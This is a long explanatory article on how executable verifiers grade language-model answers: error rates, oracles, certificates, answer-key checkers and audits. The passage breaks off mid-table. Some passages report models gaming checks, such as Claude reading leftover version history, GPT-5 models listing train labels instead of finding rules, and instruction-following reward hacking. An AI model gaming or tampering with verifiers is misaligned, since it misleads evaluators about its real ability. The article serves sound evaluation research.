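# Executable verifiers as ground truth for language-model evaluation: how they are built, checked and what they can certify

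## What an executable verifier is and how it labels an answer

An executable verifier is a program that takes a language model's answer and returns pass or fail, with no person judging the answer while the program runs. To measure what a model can do, developers and researchers give it a set of tasks, often a few hundred, run a verifier on every answer and report the share that passed. In most cases nobody reads the answers afterwards. The verdict becomes the answer's label, and pass rates and leaderboards are based on these labels.

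These programs go by several names. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls them "code-based graders", and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls them programmatic verifiers. Verification is harder than it looks because, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerifierBench*, a verifier has to accept every valid solution and reject everything else, while a solver needs only one.

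Executable verification spread through code benchmarks. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, asks the model for one short Python function and runs it on a few prepared inputs. Later benchmarks apply the same principle to larger tasks. SWE-bench gives the model a real software repository with a reported problem and runs the repository's tests on the model's modified code. Agents, models that act through a browser, a terminal or other tools, change their environment, so their verifiers inspect files, settings or database rows. In the web benchmark WebArena, for example, a check confirms that an order exists in the shop's backend rather than relying on the confirmation page. In formal mathematics, the answer is a proof in a language such as Lean, and a proof checker checks every step.

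### One task, from prompt to label

Suppose an evaluation contains this task: write a Python program that reads a line of whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 and prints the second-largest, counting repeated numbers once. Every line holds at least two different numbers. That text is the specification, meaning everything the model receives about what counts as success. The model replies with some code, perhaps wrapped in a friendly explanation. A grading harness, the surrounding code that runs everything and collects the results, cuts the explanation away and saves the program to a file. The saved program is the candidate. The verifier could look like this:

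```python
import subprocess

TESTS = [("3 9 7", "7"), ("10 -4 2", "2"), ("8 6", "6")]

def verify(path):
    for given, expected in TESTS:
        run = subprocess.run(["python", path], input=given,
                             capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=5)
        if run.stdout.strip() != expected:
            return "FAIL"
    return "PASS"
```

The verifier runs the candidate three times, each time giving it a line of numbers and comparing the printed text with the expected text, character by character. If there is any mismatch, the label is FAIL. Real pipelines can be just as short. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) includes a complete one on a single line, which sends the prompt to the model, runs the Python code that comes back, and checks that the output contains "hello world".

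The verdict is a proxy for the candidate's intended correctness. This is correctness as the evaluation's designers define it, whether or not the verifier checks it. In this example, a correct candidate prints the right value for every permitted line of numbers. There are far too many such lines to try them all, so the verifier tries three.

### Two wrong verdicts

One model answers with this program:

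`print(sorted(int(x) for x in input().split())[-2])`

The program sorts the numbers and prints the second from the end. This value is correct on all three tests, so the verifier returns PASS. Given the line "5 5 3", the program prints 5, but the correct answer is 3 because the specification counts repeated numbers once. No test contains a repeated number, so the verifier accepts an incorrect program, an error called a false acceptance.

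Models do make this mistake. The software company MacPaw publishes language models' answers to a Swift version of HumanEval, which includes the nearly identical task of returning the second-smallest element of an array, or nil if there is none. Several of the recorded answers sort the array and return the second item. These programs fail only two of the test suite's seven assertions, both of which use the array [1, 1]. They pass another test with repeats, [1, 1, 1, 1, 0], because the repeated number is not the smallest. To catch the mistake, a test author therefore has to include an array whose smallest element is repeated.

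A second model answers the original task with this:

`print(sorted({float(x) for x in input().split()})[-2])`

The curly brackets build a set, which drops repeats, so the program computes the right value on every permitted line. But it reads the numbers as decimals and prints "7.0" where the expected output is "7", so the verifier returns FAIL on the first test. This is a false rejection, because the specification did not fix a number format and the authors would accept 7.0 if they saw it.

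Anthropic describes a similar case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found that the grading penalised "96.12" where the key held "96.124991…", that some specifications were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random outcomes no one could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less constrained setup for the agent, the score was 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the increase came from number formats alone.

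### Two error rates

Verdict and intended correctness combine in four ways:

| | Candidate is correct | Candidate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier returns PASS | right verdict (share *s* of correct candidates) | false acceptance (share *f* of wrong candidates) |
| Verifier returns FAIL | false rejection (share 1 − *s* of correct candidates) | right verdict (share 1 − *f* of wrong candidates) |

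Each column has its own denominator. If 40 of 100 candidates are correct and the verifier passes 36 of those, *s* is 0.9. If it also passes 3 of the 60 wrong ones, *f* is 0.05. A perfect verifier has *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, and anyone who knows both numbers can correct a pass rate for the verifier's mistakes. Neither number is much use alone, because a program that always returns FAIL has *f* = 0 and one that always returns PASS has *s* = 1. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call *f* the false-positive rate and 1 − *s* the false-negative rate. Yin and colleagues report *s* as the true positive rate and 1 − *f* as the true negative rate.

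Both *s* and *f* depend on which model is answering as well as on the verifier, so error rates measured on last year's models may not hold for this year's. For the task above, *f* is 0 if every wrong candidate prints the largest number, because the three tests catch them all, but it is 1 if every wrong candidate mishandles only repeats, because the tests miss them all. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured case of a verifier that worked without a reference answer. Its true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers got stronger, so *f* rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

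### The test-oracle problem

Software engineers had to check whether outputs were correct long before language models existed. Running a program on an input is easy, but checking the result can be hard. Engineers call whatever determines whether the output is right a test oracle, a term that first appeared in William Howden's work in 1978. The difficulty of obtaining one is called the test-oracle problem.

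In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle *D* as a function that maps a record of a program's behaviour to true or false. They also define an ideal oracle *G*, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer and which nobody can know "in all but the most trivial cases". *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right (*D* implies *G*) and complete if it accepts everything that is right (*G* implies *D*). They add that oracles cannot, in general, be both. In the notation above, a sound verifier has *f* = 0 and a complete one has *s* = 1, whatever candidates it is given. People who evaluate language models often use "ground truth" for the label that their program produced, which is *D*, and this is harmless only while the two error rates stay small.

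Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest identifying where an oracle gets its right answers by asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. Their example is a function that decides whether 1900 was a leap year. One could defend the answer "no" by citing a written rule, since 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Citing the function's own past output is a weaker defence, because one could defend a wrong answer the same way if the function had a bug from the start.

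The same question applies to the expected outputs in the small verifier above. If the authors worked them out from the specification, the specification supports them. But authors often get expected outputs by running a reference solution, which is an answer they believe is correct. If that solution mishandles repeated numbers, adding the test "5 5 3" would make the verifier worse, because the stored output would be 5 and correct programs would fail the test.

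Some checks don't require knowing the exact answer. For example, shuffling the numbers on the line must not change what the program prints. But the faulty sorting program passes that check too. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner treats oracles as heuristics, which help people decide but sometimes lead them to the wrong decision.

### People and models as graders

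The alternatives to a program are a person and another model, and both have oracle problems of their own.

Expert grading is slow. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work products, specialists in each occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Human raters can agree much more often when the question is narrower. Raters for *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for agents, gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time on criteria such as computed values, tolerances and required fields. Ranking whole documents differs from checking single criteria, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that some of the objectivity people credit to executable verifiers comes from the choice of task, because people would mostly agree on anything a program can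 check.

A model acting as judge reads the answer and issues a verdict. It costs more to run than a short program but much less than an hour of an expert's time, and it can grade answers that no simple program could. The automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five points below the experts' agreement with one another. A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers gave judges identical input repeatedly and found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

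A judge can also be consistent across repeated runs and still be unreliable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 14 judge models that choose the better of two answers. On the test set JudgeBench, the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest run-to-run reliability (0.979, where 1 is perfect), yet it changed its verdict on 37% of items when the two answers swapped places, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

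The same caution applies to programs, since the verifier above will reject "7.0" every time, on any machine. But repeatability makes the fault easy to repair. Once someone notices it, the maintainers can correct the comparison and regrade the saved candidates without running the model again. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, reflects this in its version numbers: a changed verifier raises the second number and calls for regrading, while a changed prompt or environment raises the first and calls for new runs. A label therefore belongs to a candidate and a particular version of the verifier. Maintaining executable verifiers also takes more work than running them. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers fixed problems in 19 tasks, across their instructions, environments and verifiers.

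Programs also tend to err by rejecting correct answers, while model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances for a rule-based checker, compared with 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances for a language model. There are exceptions to both tendencies. Test suites for code are programs too, but they err mostly by accepting wrong answers, and one model-based grader in the survey wrongly accepted only 2% of answers while rejecting 39% of the correct ones.

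### Three conditions for trusting a verdict

Zhang and colleagues name three conditions for relying on a programmatic verifier: execution reliability, specification adequacy and verifier integrity. They discuss programs that reward a model during training, but the same conditions apply to evaluation.

Execution reliability means that the check ran properly. If the machine runs out of memory, the operating system may kill a correct candidate before it prints anything. The small verifier then compares an empty text with "7" and returns FAIL, the same verdict it gives a wrong answer. Yin and colleagues therefore keep a separate outcome, "no valid decision", for a verifier that crashes, runs out of time or returns garbled output. That outcome does not cover a verifier that traps its own internal error and reports FAIL. Execution faults can also favour the model. Yin and colleagues threw out 35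 Terminal-Bench tasks because the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Sometimes the check does not run at all. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models.

Specification adequacy means that the conditions for a pass represent the task. Both wrong verdicts on the second-largest number are failures of adequacy, one from checking too little and the other from requiring a format that the specification left open. Anthropic mentions a subtler mismatch that the evaluation organisation METR found in its own benchmark. Some tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grading required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instructions scored worse than models that ignored the target. Such defects are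 common even in well-maintained benchmarks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, counting faults in instructions and environments as well as in verifiers. Repairs raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points, though the ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed.

Verifier integrity means that the candidate could not interfere with the check. In the example, the expected outputs sit in a file on the same machine that runs the candidate, so a program can pass without sorting anything by looking up its input in that file and printing the stored output. Agents have more opportunities to interfere because they can often edit files and run commands while they work, which lets them alter the tests. Interference can also involve files outside the verifier. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude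 gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts at the same task. More tests would have caught the program that mishandles repeats, but they don't help against a candidate that can read the answers. The remedy is to keep the answers, the tests and the traces of earlier attempts out of the candidate's reach.

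## Checking an answer directly against the conditions of the task

The verifier for second-largest numbers compared each output with a stored one. Other tasks need no stored answer, because a program can recognise a correct answer from its properties. Suppose a model has to write 8,051 as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The verifier multiplies the model's two numbers and compares the product with 8,051. The answer 83 × 97 passes, and the person who wrote the verifier didn't need to know it beforehand.

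A program can check the answers to many puzzles and constructions directly against the conditions of the task. To check a completed sudoku, it confirms that the printed clues are still in place and that every row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9. To check a timetable, it looks for clashes. Direct checking is most useful when a task has many right answers, because it accepts all of them, while a stored answer key usually holds only one. If the program can read the answer and checks exactly the conditions in the specification, it will not accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Errors arise when the program's conditions differ from those in the specification, or when the answer alone does not show whether a condition is met.

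### A shortest path and its certificate

Suppose a model is asked for the shortest route from A to D in a network of four one-way roads, and it answers A–C–D, with length 4. A program can confirm that both roads exist, run in the right direction and have a total length of 4. But it could also confirm that A–B–D is a valid route with length 6, so checking a route by itself does not show that it is the shortest.

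With four roads, the verifier could try every route. On harder problems, it would need a built-in solver, and a bug in that solver would produce wrong labels. The task can instead require a certificate, extra data that lets a simple program confirm the answer. Here the certificate gives each place a number called its potential: A 0, B 2, C 3, D 4. The program checks that the potential rises along each road by no more than the road's length.

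| Road | Length | Rise in potential |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 2 |
| B to D | 4 | 2 |
| A to C | 3 | 3 |
| C to D | 1 | 1 |

The potential rises from 0 at A to 4 at D, and no road raises it by more than the road's length, so every route from A to D is at least 4 long. A–C–D is exactly 4 long, so it is a shortest route. This argument covers every route without listing them, and it works just as well on a network with a million roads. The method also can't certify a wrong answer. To certify A–B–D as shortest, the potential would have to rise by 6 between A and D, but the two roads through C allow a rise of at most 3 + 1 = 4.

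*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a version that certifies the distances from a starting point to every place at once. The start must have distance 0, no road may break the rule above, and every other place must have an incoming road whose length, added to the distance of the place it comes from, equals its own distance. This check is correct if all lengths are positive, but it fails if a length can be zero. For example, two places might be joined by zero-length roads in both directions and be reachable only by a road of length 1. A false certificate can give both places distance 0, because the zero-length road from each one accounts for the other's distance. The check on A–C–D avoids this problem by adding up an actual route. Even a checker of a few lines depends on a proof, and whoever writes the checker has to know what the proof assumes.

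### Claims of existence and claims about all cases

A verifier can confirm that a route of length 4 exists by checking the route it is given, but directly checking that no route is shorter requires either an exhaustive search or a certificate, because that claim is about all routes. Words such as "shortest", "largest", "only" and "impossible" in a task signal a claim about all candidates, which needs the same kind of check.

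Some claims about all cases have very short certificates. Division confirms that 6 divides both 12 and 18, but not that 6 is their *greatest* common divisor. The equation 6 = 18 − 12 proves that it is, because any number that divides 12 and 18 also divides their difference. For other problems, only one of the two possible answers is known to always have a short certificate. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives the example of logical formulas built from true-or-false variables. If some assignment of values makes the formula true, that assignment is the certificate. If none does, the certificate is a proof that a program can check step by step, but the proof may be extremely long. Guaranteeing short proofs for every such formula would imply that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which is an open question. An evaluation that asks only for "yes" or "no" on such formulas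 needs a stored key, while one that asks for the assignment can check every "yes" directly.

Computer scientists developed these ideas to catch bugs in ordinary software. In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) mainly wanted to check the output of existing programs without requiring a certificate. Checkers in this tradition may use random choices and give a guarantee that holds only with high probability. McConnell and colleagues instead want the program to output a certificate with every answer. Two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, came to this view after a failure in their own software library, LEDA, which included a test of whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the test had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find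 the bug. The algorithm was correct on paper, but the answer "non-planar" alone gave users nothing to check. Later versions also output a part of the graph that cannot be drawn without crossings.

The approach also applies to language models, since they too are programs that nobody has verified. A failed check means that either the answer or only the certificate is wrong. McConnell and colleagues advise the user to distrust the answer in both cases, which is sensible for someone who has to rely on the route. In an evaluation, however, following this advice falsely rejects the answer whenever a model finds the shortest route but makes a mistake in the potentials. The verifier's author can avoid this by computing the potentials separately, since they depend on the network and not on the model's answer.

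Checkers are often small enough to prove correct. Rizkallah verified a shortest-path checker in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, and *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* includes a formally verified checker for sorting.

### Counterexamples

A conjecture about all cases falls to a single counterexample, so refuting one is a claim of existence. A counterexample can be very hard to find and still take moments to check, as happened with the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture concerns maps whose output coordinates are polynomials in the input coordinates. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is invertible, so no two points land in the same place. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced this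 counterexample, found with the company's model Claude Fable:

```
F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),
               y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),
               2x − 3x²y − x³z )
```

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check the three points by hand, and a computer algebra system can expand the determinant. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification" and explains why a brute-force search would probably have missed the map. Each of the map's three coordinates is a polynomial of degree at most seven, with only 120 coefficients to adjust, but all 1,329 possible non-constant terms in the determinant must cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal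 Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), dated the day the counterexample was announced.

A program for this check has to test every condition of the conjecture, including the easy ones. If it doesn't check that the map is polynomial, it will accept (eˣ, ye⁻ˣ, z). The Jacobian determinant of this map is 1 everywhere, and over the complex numbers the map sends both (0, 0, 0) and (2πi, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0). But it is not a counterexample to the conjecture, because eˣ is not a polynomial.

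Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, built such checks for 4,707 conjectures. They made each conjecture by removing one hypothesis from an undergraduate theorem, which usually makes the statement false. A language model then wrote a separate Python verifier for each conjecture. A candidate counterexample is a one-line expression that describes a mathematical object, and the verifier tests whether the object satisfies each remaining hypothesis and whether the conclusion fails for it.

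To see how often the verdicts were right, the researchers sampled 177 answers from models they had trained, and one of them judged each answer independently of the verifier. The judge confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. The four disputed decisions had different causes:

- The verifier accepted an object that satisfied the remaining hypotheses but did not make the conclusion fail.
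- It accepted a malformed construction of a field, a type of number system.
- It rejected a valid matrix because the model wrote `Matrix` where the program needed `sympy.Matrix`. The prompt itself had shown the short form.
- It rejected the answer "NONE" to a conjecture that was still true without the missing hypothesis, so no counterexample existed.

Zouak and colleagues attributed none of the four cases to a faulty verifier. Their conclusion is convincing for the two rejections, which came from a misleading prompt and a bad task, but harder to accept for the first case, because one of the verifier's functions was to test whether the conclusion fails.

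They also report the 2 wrong acceptances out of 101 as a false-accept rate of 2.0%. This is the share of *acceptances* that were wrong, whereas *f* is the share of *wrong candidates* that the verifier accepted. The verifier accepted 2 of the 76 wrong candidates in the sample, so *f* was 2.6%. It accepted 99 of the 101 correct candidates, so *s* was 98%. The two false-accept figures are similar here only because the sample held similar numbers of acceptances and rejections. The count of false rejections may be too low, because the judge counted several other rejections as correct despite noting that the mathematics was right and only the Python was wrong. If intended correctness means correct mathematics, *s* was lower than 98%.

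### Instructions about form

Instructions about an answer's form also suit direct checks. Prompts in the benchmark IFEval (2023) combine a request with requirements on length, keywords or format, and a short program checks each requirement. IFBench (2025) extends the method to a wider range of requirements.

Even these simple programs contain mistakes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists several in IFEval. One prompt required the character "#" at least four times, but the program could count only the letters a to z. Another required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas, so no answer could satisfy it.

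Careful testing can find most such mistakes. For *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a benchmark that puts up to 20 instructions in one prompt, the researchers labelled answers by hand without seeing the programs' results. They found and fixed one bug, in which a program mistook the opening line of a code block for a short title. After that, 18 of the 19 programs they audited agreed with the hand labels on every answer. The exception checked for at least two named sources and wrongly rejected 3 of 15 answers. It may have failed because recognising a named source, unlike counting words, takes some understanding of the text. The samples were small, with 15 to 31 answers per program. A program that is wrong 18% of the time still has about a 5% chance of judging 15 answers in a row correctly.

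A bigger problem is that even programs that work perfectly check only the added requirements, not whether the response answers the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave models IFBench requests with and without the added requirement. Three language-model judges rated how well each response answered the request, from 1 to 10. Without the added requirement, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantive explanation, which scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program passed this response, but the judges scored it 2.00.

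The pattern held across the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested. All of them answered well when given the request alone, and those that satisfied the most requirements tended to lose the most quality when the requirements were added. Some loss is expected, since a strict requirement can make a good answer harder to write, and the models that rate quality make errors. But training experiments showed a similar tradeoff. When the researchers trained five small models with the programs' verdicts as the reward, the average share of requirements satisfied rose from 27% to 45%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0. In one of these models, the average response shrank from 485 tokens (word fragments) to 152.

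Accepting "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is correct if the score is supposed to measure only whether a response meets a stated requirement, but it is a false acceptance if the score is supposed to measure instruction following in general. People do use the score as a general measure. The evaluation platform Artificial Analysis, for example, rates instruction following by IFBench's requirement scores alone.

### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

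The IFBench program did not check half of the prompt, but even a check that covers the whole task can accept answers that defeat the task's purpose. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a benchmark in which the model is given descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a logical rule that separates them. In a tiny version, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

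People can write the same rule in many ways, so comparing an answer's text with a stored rule would reject correct answers. The verifier instead applies the proposed rule to the trains and checks that it picks out all the eastbound ones and no others. The answer "train0 is eastbound" also passes this check, although it only repeats the label from the prompt. GPT-5 mini gave such answers, listing the eastbound trains by name. GPT-5 once gave a less obvious version, written as a rule that identified trains by the names of their individual cars.

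The remedy is to check the answer again on an equivalent task. The program gives every train and car a new name but keeps their colours and other attributes. The red-car rule still works after train0 becomes t1, but the statement "train0 is eastbound" fails because no train has that name any more. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check but fails the second.

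The second check greatly changed some results. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% and took a shortcut on 184 (74%), so the original verifier would have scored it at about 77%. GPT-5, a much stronger model, found a real rule for 50% and took one shortcut, so the original verifier would have ranked it far below GPT-5 nano. The same verifier on the same tasks had an error rate *f* of about 0.76 for GPT-5 nano and below 0.01 for GPT-5. For GPT-4o, which took no shortcuts, *f* was zero.

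Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifier rewards. Their comparison of existing models is only suggestive, since they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three openly documented models trained this way took no shortcuts. Stronger evidence comes from their training experiment, in which they trained two copies of one model and varied only the verifier. With the original verifier as the reward, the scores on the two checks diverged after about 250 steps, and the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. The gap stayed near zero when the renaming check was the reward.

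Renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could still pass both checks by writing out the full description of every eastbound train and joining the descriptions with "or", as long as no westbound train fitted one of them. Testing the rule on new trains would catch this, but it could also reject valid rules. If every red car in the examples is short and every other car is long, "has a red car" and "has a short car" pick out the same trains. A new train with a long red car and no short cars would fit only the first rule, so the test would reject one of the two. A limit on the rule's length would reject a long list without rejecting either of these rules, and the prompt already asks for a minimal rule.

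## Comparing an answer with a stored key

For many questions, a program that checked the answer directly would have to solve the question itself. A benchmark for such questions instead stores the right answer, called the key, and a program compares each model's answer with it. This comparison is difficult because the same answer can be written in many ways, and the program has to recognise all of them without accepting wrong answers.

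### From a written response to a verdict

Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the key is 1/2. Four models answer 1/2, 0.5, `\frac{1}{2}` and 50%, all of which are correct. The third is written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that models often use for mathematics. A typical checker extracts the answer from the response, normalises it, parses it and compares it with the key. An error at any of these steps can make the checker mark a correct answer wrong.

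**Extraction.** The program has to find the final answer in a response that may run to several pages. Prompts often ask the model to put the answer in a box, `\boxed{...}`. A search pattern that stops at the first closing brace will cut `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` down to `\frac{1`. If there is no box, some programs take the last number in the text, which reads 0.5 correctly but turns 1/2 into 2 and 50% into 50.

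Extraction alone can change a published score. *The Metanym Game* (2026) tested 12 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and compared its answer extractor with a second one written without looking at the first. The two programs agreed on every response from ten models. Most of the disagreements on Gemini models arose because the second program missed boxed answers. Counting only responses that explicitly stated a final answer lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 80.8% to 77.3%. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger effect on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where changing the extraction method can shift scores by up to 10 points.

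**Normalisation.** Next, the program removes harmless variation, such as spaces, dollar signs and final full stops. It may also rewrite `\frac{1}{2}` as 1/2. However, deleting the percent sign from 50% leaves 50, which will not match 1/2 at any later step. A checker published by inclusionAI divides by 100 instead, which gives 0.5.

A bare number may be right when a question asks for a percentage. GitHub user ArtiomNosov reported in *Enhance percentage handling to accept raw numbers without % symbol* that Math-Verify, a widely used checker from the company Hugging Face, treated "28%" and "28 percent" as equal but not "28%" and "28". For a question that asks for a fraction, 28 would be a hundred times too large. A program that compares only the answer with the key cannot tell whether the question asked for a percentage or a fraction.

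**Parsing.** The program then turns the text into a number or a formula. Python's built-in number converter reads 0.5 but raises an error on 1/2, so a checker that uses it cannot read this key. The algebra library SymPy reads 1/2 as an exact fraction, but it needs a separate LaTeX parser for `\frac{1}{2}`. Its ordinary parser also fails on 50%, because Python treats the percent sign as a remainder operator and expects a second number after it. A checker in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* reports an error instead of marking the answer wrong when it cannot parse the answer or the key.

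A text comparison accepts only 1/2, unless normalisation has rewritten the other answers to match the key. All four answers equal 0.5, so a numerical comparison accepts them all if the earlier steps converted them properly. Numerical checks usually allow a small tolerance for rounding. Formulas with variables need a symbolic comparison, which subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. Math-Verify can also compare sets. In an example from its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, it accepts {1,2,3,4} for the key {1,3} ∪ {2,4}. No algorithm can decide equality for every pair of expressions, so symbolic checkers sometimes fail to reach a verdict. Many programs therefore try text, numerical and symbolic comparisons in turn, and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds.

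### Rewriting the key to test the checker

Counting false rejections usually requires labelling a large sample of answers by hand. Xin (2026) avoided this in *Where the Verifier Fails* by building correct answers from the keys. Adding a full stop to `\frac{1}{2}` doesn't change its value, so a checker that rejects the result has made an error. False acceptances can be found in a similar way, by adding 1 to a key and checking whether the wrong number is accepted. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It resembles the shuffling check on the second-largest number, except that here the program under test is the checker.

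Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 keys, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from mathematics datasets. Four configurations produced a total of 307,420 verdicts on the results: Math-Verify with its default LaTeX reader, Math-Verify with only its plain-expression reader, a text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, and a cascade that compares text, then numbers, then symbols. Xin listed the kinds of rewrite that each configuration is supposed to handle and calculated its acceptance rate on those alone. The last column below instead counts all 31,266 equivalent rewrites, using the rejection rates Xin reports for the excluded ones.

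| Configuration | Rewrites it claims to handle | Share of those accepted | Share of all equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87% |
| Three-stage cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 42% |

The configurations Xin compares were tested on different sets of rewrites, although Xin describes their range of 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs. On the same inputs, the range is about 42% to 87%, and the text normaliser no longer ranks first. The main conclusion still holds, since the choice of checker can decide whether a correct answer passes.

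The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Their acceptance rates imply that the LaTeX configuration accepted about 44% of the rewrites that the plain-expression configuration rejected, and the reverse happened for about 6%, so neither is just a stricter version of the other. Some disagreement is expected because the plain-expression reader is not meant to handle every LaTeX form, but a benchmark report that names only "Math-Verify" omits a setting that can change many verdicts.

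Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's. Both accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop or line break was added at the end. The 93.0% partly reflects the design of the audit, in which half of all the equivalent rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation, so failure rates allow a fairer comparison. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites but only about 3% of the others combined. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewrites involving sets, but the audit included few of them.

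The cascade, by contrast, returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites, and it accepted all of those. It crashed or failed to parse the answer on the rest, so it needs a better parser rather than a looser comparison.

These rates don't measure how many points a model would lose on a benchmark, because models don't produce all 43 kinds of rewrite equally often. For example, the bug triggered by a full stop at the end of a boxed answer doesn't affect the score of a model that never puts one there.

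### Why a tolerance accepts wrong integers

The same audit found a false acceptance that depends on the size of the key. The cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most 0.01%. With *a* for the answer, *k* for the key and *t* for the tolerance, the rule is

|*a* − *k*| ≤ *t* × |*k*|

The rule accepts an integer answer that is off by one whenever |*k*| ≥ 1/*t*, because the permitted difference, *t*|*k*|, is then at least 1. With *t* = 0.0001, this happens for keys of 10,000 or more in absolute value. A key of 9,000 permits a difference of 0.9, so 9,001 fails, while a key of 10,000 permits a difference of 1, so 10,001 passes.

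Xin's results match this derivation. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers it judged for keys below 10,000 and accepted all 206 for larger keys. The other three configurations accepted none. The cascade's overall false acceptance rate was 16.0%, but that figure depends on the share of large keys in the sample. A benchmark whose answers are all below 1,000 would never trigger the fault, while one on counting large collections might trigger it constantly.

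The exact threshold also depends on the code. Python's `isclose` function multiplies the tolerance by the larger of the two numbers, so it already accepts 10,000 for a key of 9,999.

A smaller tolerance raises the size at which off-by-one integers start to pass, but it also rejects more rounded answers. The checker in HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* has a default tolerance of one part in a billion, so off-by-one integers pass only from a billion upwards. But it would reject 85.71 for a key of 600/7, which the cascade's 0.01% tolerance allows. Claude Opus 4.5 lost points on CORE-Bench for answering 96.12 when the key was 96.124991…, and that answer would also pass at 0.01% and fail at one part in a billion. A better rule compares exact integers exactly and applies a tolerance only where the question permits rounding. Whoever writes the keys then has to record which ones are exact, since a key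 of 300,000 could be a count or a rounded speed.

### False rejections of models' own answers

Two earlier studies tested rule-based checkers on real model answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the key, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran three checkers on the responses from one of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They repeated the test on WebInstruct-Verified, a general-science dataset that also covers subjects such as finance.

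The table gives recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, which is *s*.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
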